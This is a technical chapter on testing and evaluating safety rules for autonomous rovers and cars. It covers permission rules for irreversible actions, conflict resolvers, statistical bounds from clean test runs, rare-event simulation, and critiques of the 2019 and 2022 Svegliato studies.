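Huang and colleagues ran the same foundation model with two other rules. The K-replanner rule requires verified preconditions for every action, and the FF-Replan rule lets the rover act on anything not known to be false. They tested each rule in 27 rover runs on nine missions with unexpected faults or wrong records. The last row comes from 21,000 simplified trials per rule, which had perfect sensors and used a search planner instead of the foundation model.

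| | AKR | K-replanner | FF-Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rover runs out of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time in seconds | 991 | 1,098 | 801 |
| Trials with a hazardous action | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The K-replanner was as safe as AKR, so the safety comes from the strict rule for irreversible actions. Being equally strict about reversible actions took extra time and sometimes blocked the task. For example, the rover needed empty jaws to read a serial plate, but under the K-replanner rule it couldn't put an item down until it had verified that the space was free.

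In the simplified trials, Huang and colleagues also sabotaged plans by moving irreversible actions to the front or deleting the measurements before them. None of the false preconditions behind FF-Replan's 2,033 hazardous trials came from this sabotage. In 1,405 of these trials the rover had never checked the fact, in 616 a check had been inconclusive, and in 12 the inventory was wrong. A rule that treats unknown facts as probably fine is therefore dangerous even with ordinary plans. In the full rover runs, AKR withheld 23 irreversible actions, 19 of which the foundation model had proposed without any sabotage.

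The AKR study also tested two conventional systems: hand-written procedures in the plan-execution language PLEXIL, and the planner EUROPA, which sends its plans to PLEXIL. In their original form, neither completed any of the seven missions with unforeseen or successive faults, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on them. After engineers diagnosed six of the faults and revised the systems, PLEXIL handled four and EUROPA all six. On seven routine missions, PLEXIL succeeded every time and AKR in 19 of 21 runs. AKR's routine deliveries took a median of 1,201 seconds, compared with 464 for PLEXIL. A foundation model is therefore most useful where no procedure exists.

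These times exclude the foundation model's computing time. The mission clock stopped during each call to the model, and the calls in a typical AKR run took 744 seconds in total. Earth set 925 seconds after the start, so if the clock had kept running, the rover could easily have missed its chance to ask for permission.

The sensors were wrong in 0.26 per cent of conclusive judgments about whether an action had worked, and in 0.72 per cent of other sensed values overall. The error rate for those other values varied widely by source. Serial-plate readings were wrong 0.57 per cent of the time, and readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong 4.69 per cent of the time. In the simplified trials, hazardous actions first appeared at an error rate of 5 per cent, where they occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials.

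A more serious weakness is how AKR separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. It treats picking up and putting down an item as reversible, which they are when they succeed. But the rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 AKR runs ended because of a dropped item. These drops don't count as hazardous actions, because the definition covers only actions that the designers had labelled irreversible. An engineer who adopts the rule should classify actions by what can happen when they fail.

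### A permission rule is not a conflict resolver

The lunar system has one planner and one permission rule, with no parallel safety processes that could disagree. Hazards appear only as preconditions, so the executor needs no severity levels, risk figures or weights, but it also can't weigh one danger against another. Suppose the rover is in front of the dark line as the storm approaches, and the engineer has labelled the crossing irreversible, with the precondition that the line is not a crevice. If no measurement can determine whether it is a crevice, the rover holds, at a total risk of 0.030. A resolver that adds the risks would select a slow crossing, at a total risk of 0.014.

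A resolver can make the opposite mistake with cargo. If the estimated risk that the stand is occupied is low enough, the resolver may approve a handover that a reading of a few seconds would have shown to be wrong. A rover could use safety processes and a resolver for driving, and the permission rule for a short list of operations it can't undo.

With a learned task process, the resolver also has to allow for errors in the planner's estimates of delay. Suppose a lost rover counts as 2,000 minutes of delay, and the planner wrongly reports that driving slowly takes 18 minutes longer than driving fast, when the true figure is 10. The weighted score for slow driving rises from 38 to 46, above the 44 for fast driving. A resolver that picks the lowest score therefore chooses fast driving, and the rover's total risk rises from 0.014 to 0.022. A resolver that compares risks first, with a tolerance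 of 0.005, rules out fast driving before it compares delays. At worst, a much larger error could make it choose the detour, at a total risk of 0.018.

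## Testing the system and reading the results

Every risk figure in the rover's tables comes from a model. To find out how the finished system behaves, an engineer has to run it many times, usually in simulation, and count what happens. It is best to choose the measures before the first run, because afterwards the engineer might pick the ones that came out well.

### What to count

The test should record the number of events at each severity level, the interference with the task, and whether the rover completed the task.

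Losses of the rover matter most, but they are usually too rare to show which of two designs is safer. Chance could easily explain a difference between 3 and 5 losses in 1,000 runs of each design, but almost certainly not a difference between 90 and 150 wheel slips. Losses and slips still need separate counts, because a design that drives slowly along the edge might slip more often but fall over it less often. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly counts a car blocking a fire truck or driving past a stopped school bus as a safety incident, even when nobody is hurt. Near misses are also worth logging, for example by recording the rover's smallest distance from the edge during each run.

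A measure of interference has to cover the whole mission, not just a single departure from the plan. The engineer can calculate it by running the same mission with the safety processes on and then off, and subtracting the second run's time from the first's.

Unfinished missions need their own column in the results table, because a rover can avoid every crevice by not moving. They can also distort the average time. If nine missions take 60 minutes each and a tenth takes 200, the average is 74 minutes. With a deadline of 180 minutes, the tenth mission is unfinished and the average of the other nine falls to 60 minutes, although the rover is no faster.

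### Choosing what to compare

The basic comparison is between the task process alone, the task process with each safety process separately, and the complete system. Here are invented results for 1,000 simulated missions per version:

| Version | Lost to crevice | Lost to storm | Out of time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task process alone | 40 | 10 | 0 | 950 |
| With crevice process | 8 | 26 | 6 | 960 |
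| With storm process | 46 | 4 | 0 | 950 |
| With both and a resolver | 12 | 9 | 14 | 965 |
| Joint model | 10 | 7 | 3 | 980 |

The crevice process prevents 32 falls but slows the rover down, which adds 16 storm losses. The storm process makes the rover hurry, which prevents 6 storm losses but causes 6 falls, so it would appear to have no effect in a table that showed only total losses. Together, the two processes and the resolver cut losses from 50 to 21.

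Comparing the split system with the joint model shows how much splitting the model hurts performance. The joint model loses 17 rovers and the split system loses 21, a difference that could be chance. But only 3 of the joint model's missions run out of time, against 14 for the split system, and chance would produce a gap that large at most about once in 80 comparisons. In this example, the designers should therefore look for wasted time before they adjust the risk figures.

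If a joint model of the full mission is too large to solve, the engineer can make this comparison on a small map. The result may not hold on large maps, where the rover has more ways around a hazard.

These versions don't show whether good results come from the resolver's particular rule. To test this, the engineer has to keep the processes fixed and change only the rule. If a simple ranking of the processes works just as well, the more complicated rule has no added benefit.

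Every version should face the same missions, with the same crevices and storm times, because the same number of runs then gives much better evidence. If rule A loses 20 rovers in 1,000 missions and rule B loses 10 in 1,000 different missions, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 15 comparisons. If the missions were the same and both rules lost the rover in 8 of them, the engineer can ignore those 8. That leaves 12 missions in which only A lost the rover and 2 in which only B did. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 77 comparisons.

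### Varying the hazards and corrupting the models

A resolver has little to do when its processes agree, so a test in which only 3 of 1,000 missions contain conflicting recommendations reveals almost nothing about the arbitration rule, even if the results look good. The engineer should count these conflicts and build missions that produce more of them, for example by placing the only shelter on the far side of a crevice. Four crevice densities and four storm arrival times give 16 combinations. The engineer should report the results for each separately, because an average could hide a combination in which the rover is nearly always lost.

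The next step is to make the processes' models wrong on purpose. The simulator keeps the true probabilities, while the processes calculate with false ones. An engineer can also

- remove a variable, such as dust, from one process but not from the simulator
- delay or drop the recommendations of one process
- freeze a sensor that several processes share
- add a hazard that no process monitors.

Changing one thing at a time shows which error does the damage. Changing two together can reveal a failure that neither causes alone.

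In front of the dark line, the resolver chose to drive slowly because the assumed probability of falling into a crevice at that speed was 0.04. If the simulator uses 0.16 instead, driving slowly loses about eight more rovers per 1,000 crossings than taking the detour. The engineer would need more than 5,000 runs of each action, on separate sets of missions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so a few hundred runs with no visible harm don't show that the system tolerates the error.

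### How little a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each run, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs the bound is about 0.003. A rover that really gets lost on 3 missions in 1,000 would still have about one chance in twenty of producing this perfect record. The number of runs grows quickly as the bound gets stricter:

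| Upper bound per run | Runs needed with no loss | Runs needed with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A single rover would need about 342 years to complete three million real missions of one hour each, but 100 processors could simulate them in about three and a half days at ten seconds per mission. Huang and colleagues' lunar planner took no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials. If the trials are independent, this gives an upper bound of about 0.00014 on the probability of a hazardous action in a trial, but only for conditions like those tested.

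Runs are often less independent than they look. If a team runs 100 missions on each of ten maps, and whether the rover fails depends mostly on the map, the evidence is closer to that from ten independent runs than from 1,000. Ten independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.26 on the probability of failure.

The hazard also has to occur during the test. If the rover completes 1,000 missions without a loss but meets a storm in only 50 of them, the upper bound on the probability of losing it in a storm is about 0.06. An owner who plans to send the rover out in the storm season needs that figure, because the bound of 0.003 for all missions applies only if storms remain as rare as in the test.

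A change to the system restarts the count of runs. If the team repairs a fault after run 700 and the remaining 300 runs are clean, the bound for the repaired system is 0.01. The team should draw new missions for those 300 runs, because a repair tuned to the mission that revealed the fault may work only on that mission.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Most runs of a reliable system contain nothing dangerous. Rare-event simulation concentrates the computing time on the few that do.

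The simplest version includes the hazard in every simulated mission. Suppose a severe gust strikes one mission in 10,000 and destroys the rover in 1 per cent of those missions, for an overall risk of one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million missions to produce 100 losses. If every simulated mission includes a gust, 10,000 are enough. The engineer then multiplies the measured loss rate by 1/10,000 to get the overall risk, but only for losses caused by gusts. To show by ordinary simulation that the rover is equally safe without gusts, the engineer would still need about three million gust-free missions with no losses.

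Importance sampling is more general. It makes the dangerous events more frequent and gives each loss a smaller weight to compensate:

P(loss) ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ wⱼ

The sum covers only the runs that end in a loss, and wⱼ is the probability of run j under the true model divided by its probability in the altered simulation. Take a ten-minute drive with a 0.001 chance of a gust in each minute, which the engineer raises to 0.1. A loss in a run with gusts in exactly two of the minutes then has the weight

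(0.001/0.1)² · (0.999/0.9)⁸ ≈ 0.00023

The method works badly if the altered simulation does not account for one of the ways the rover can fail. That failure may then never appear in the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low, with no warning in the results.

Splitting works well for accidents that develop gradually. Whenever a run brings the rover closer to the edge, the simulator saves the state and starts several new runs from it. If a fall takes six stages and the rover passes from each to the next with probability 0.1, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 partial runs at each stage, 6,000 in all, the standard error is about 23 per cent of the estimate, provided the stages are nearly independent. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. Splitting helps little with accidents that have no earlier stages, such as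 an axle failing suddenly.

All of these methods estimate the risk inside the simulator, and more runs don't reduce the risk from hazards it omits. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits a hazard that destroys one rover in 100, that alone adds 0.0001 to the risk, a hundred times the target of one in a million.

For very low risks, an engineer is therefore better off combining tests with a proof, such as the argument that a rover which can always brake in time never reaches the edge. The engineer can then focus the tests on the proof's assumptions, some of which are easy to check. After 59 independent braking tests on the same kind of ground, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of stops are no longer than the longest one measured. The proof requires a limit that holds for every stop, so the engineer still has to add a margin.

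### The driving experiment of 2019

Svegliato and colleagues (2019) simulated a car on a route with twelve obstacles: three static, three dynamic, three erratic and three that only the human driver could handle. They compared an ordinary car without handlers with four versions of their own. The first version could only call on the driver, and each later one added one automated handler.

| Handlers | Incidents | Time driven autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time in seconds |
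|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 |
| Driver and static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 |
| Driver, static and dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 |
| Driver and all three | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 |

An incident is a collision or an endless wait that keeps the car from finishing the route. The table counts both together, although a collision is far more severe than waiting behind a garbage truck. The twelve incidents are potential ones, since the first would have ended the drive.

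The zero in the second row partly reflects the model's assumption that the driver can handle any obstacle. The last row is more informative because it covers nine obstacles that the automated handlers dealt with. The study does not report the number of runs or the variation between them. If the row describes a single drive, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per obstacle.

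Each new handler reduces the number of transfers by exactly three, so the car never called the driver when it had a handler for the obstacle. It may still have tried the wrong handler first, which the table would not show.

Each handler cuts the route time by about 50 seconds, or 16.7 seconds per obstacle. Svegliato and colleagues report that transferring control safely to and from the driver takes 8.0 seconds. A calculation from their percentages gives about 30 seconds for each time the driver took over, which fits 8 seconds in each direction plus roughly 14 for passing the obstacle. On this reading, 16 of the 16.7 seconds saved come from avoiding the transfers. If a transfer took 2 seconds each way, the three handlers would save about 43 seconds on the whole route instead of 151. The handlers make the car less dependent on its driver, but the experiment gives little evidence that they pass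 obstacles faster than a person.

The tests leave out some useful comparisons. No version has only the dynamic or only the erratic handler. No version is given the correct type of each obstacle in advance either, which would show how much time the car loses through uncertainty. Svegliato and colleagues ruled out a joint model because of its size, but by their formula, one with 30 intersections and one type of obstacle would have 1,200 states, which is few enough to try.

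They also drove a prototype on a real road, where it met a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They describe the demonstration as effective but report no measurements from it. It shows that the software can run on a vehicle with real sensors, but it is very weak evidence of reliability, since even three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of 63 per cent.

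The 2019 car interleaved its processes instead of running them in parallel, so neither the simulation nor the road test provides evidence about a conflict resolver.

### The rover experiment of 2022

Svegliato and colleagues presented the parallel design at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2022. According to the abstract on UMass Amherst's *Research* page, they demonstrated that the approach is effective in simulation. The abstract doesn't name the hazards or the configurations they compared, and it doesn't report the number of runs, results by severity or any loss in task performance. It therefore supports the claim that the design worked in some simulated rover missions, but not any claim about how much safer it made the rover.

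A simulation by a system's own designers can show that the algorithms run, that the resolver chooses as intended, and that one configuration does better than another in the same simulated world. It can also expose faults, because a system that fails in a world built to match its models will probably fail on Mars too.

Such a simulation can't show that the designers thought of every hazard or estimated the probabilities correctly. If the simulator and the safety processes use the same transition probabilities, the processes' predictions about the next state will match the simulator even when those probabilities are wrong. Designers who leave dust out of the crevice model may also leave it out of the simulator, and the test would then never reveal that the crevice is ten times as dangerous in a storm.

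Designers also choose the missions, the baselines and when to stop testing. Even honest designers may keep adjusting the weights until the rover does well on the missions they look at most often. A second team can reduce this problem by writing new missions and keeping them secret until the system is final. Independent measurements of soil and wheel slip would make the simulator more credible.

No other group appears to have published a test or replication of the 2022 design. A useful replication would run the same two algorithms in a different simulator, with hazards chosen by people who didn't build the system.

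### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Measurement to ask for |
|---|---|
| How bad were the failures? | Events at each severity level, per mission and per encounter with the hazard |
| Did the rover still do its job? | Missions finished, lost and out of time, adding up to the total |
| What did safety cost? | Extra time compared with the task process alone on the same missions |
| Did the resolver have anything to resolve? | Number of missions with conflicting recommendations |
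| Does the arbitration rule matter? | Losses with the same processes and a simpler rule |
| What if a model is wrong? | Losses when the true probability of an accident is two and four times the modelled one |
| Are there enough runs? | Failures and independent runs since the last change, with the 95 per cent upper bound |
| Does it work outside the designers' own tests? | Losses on new missions written by another team |
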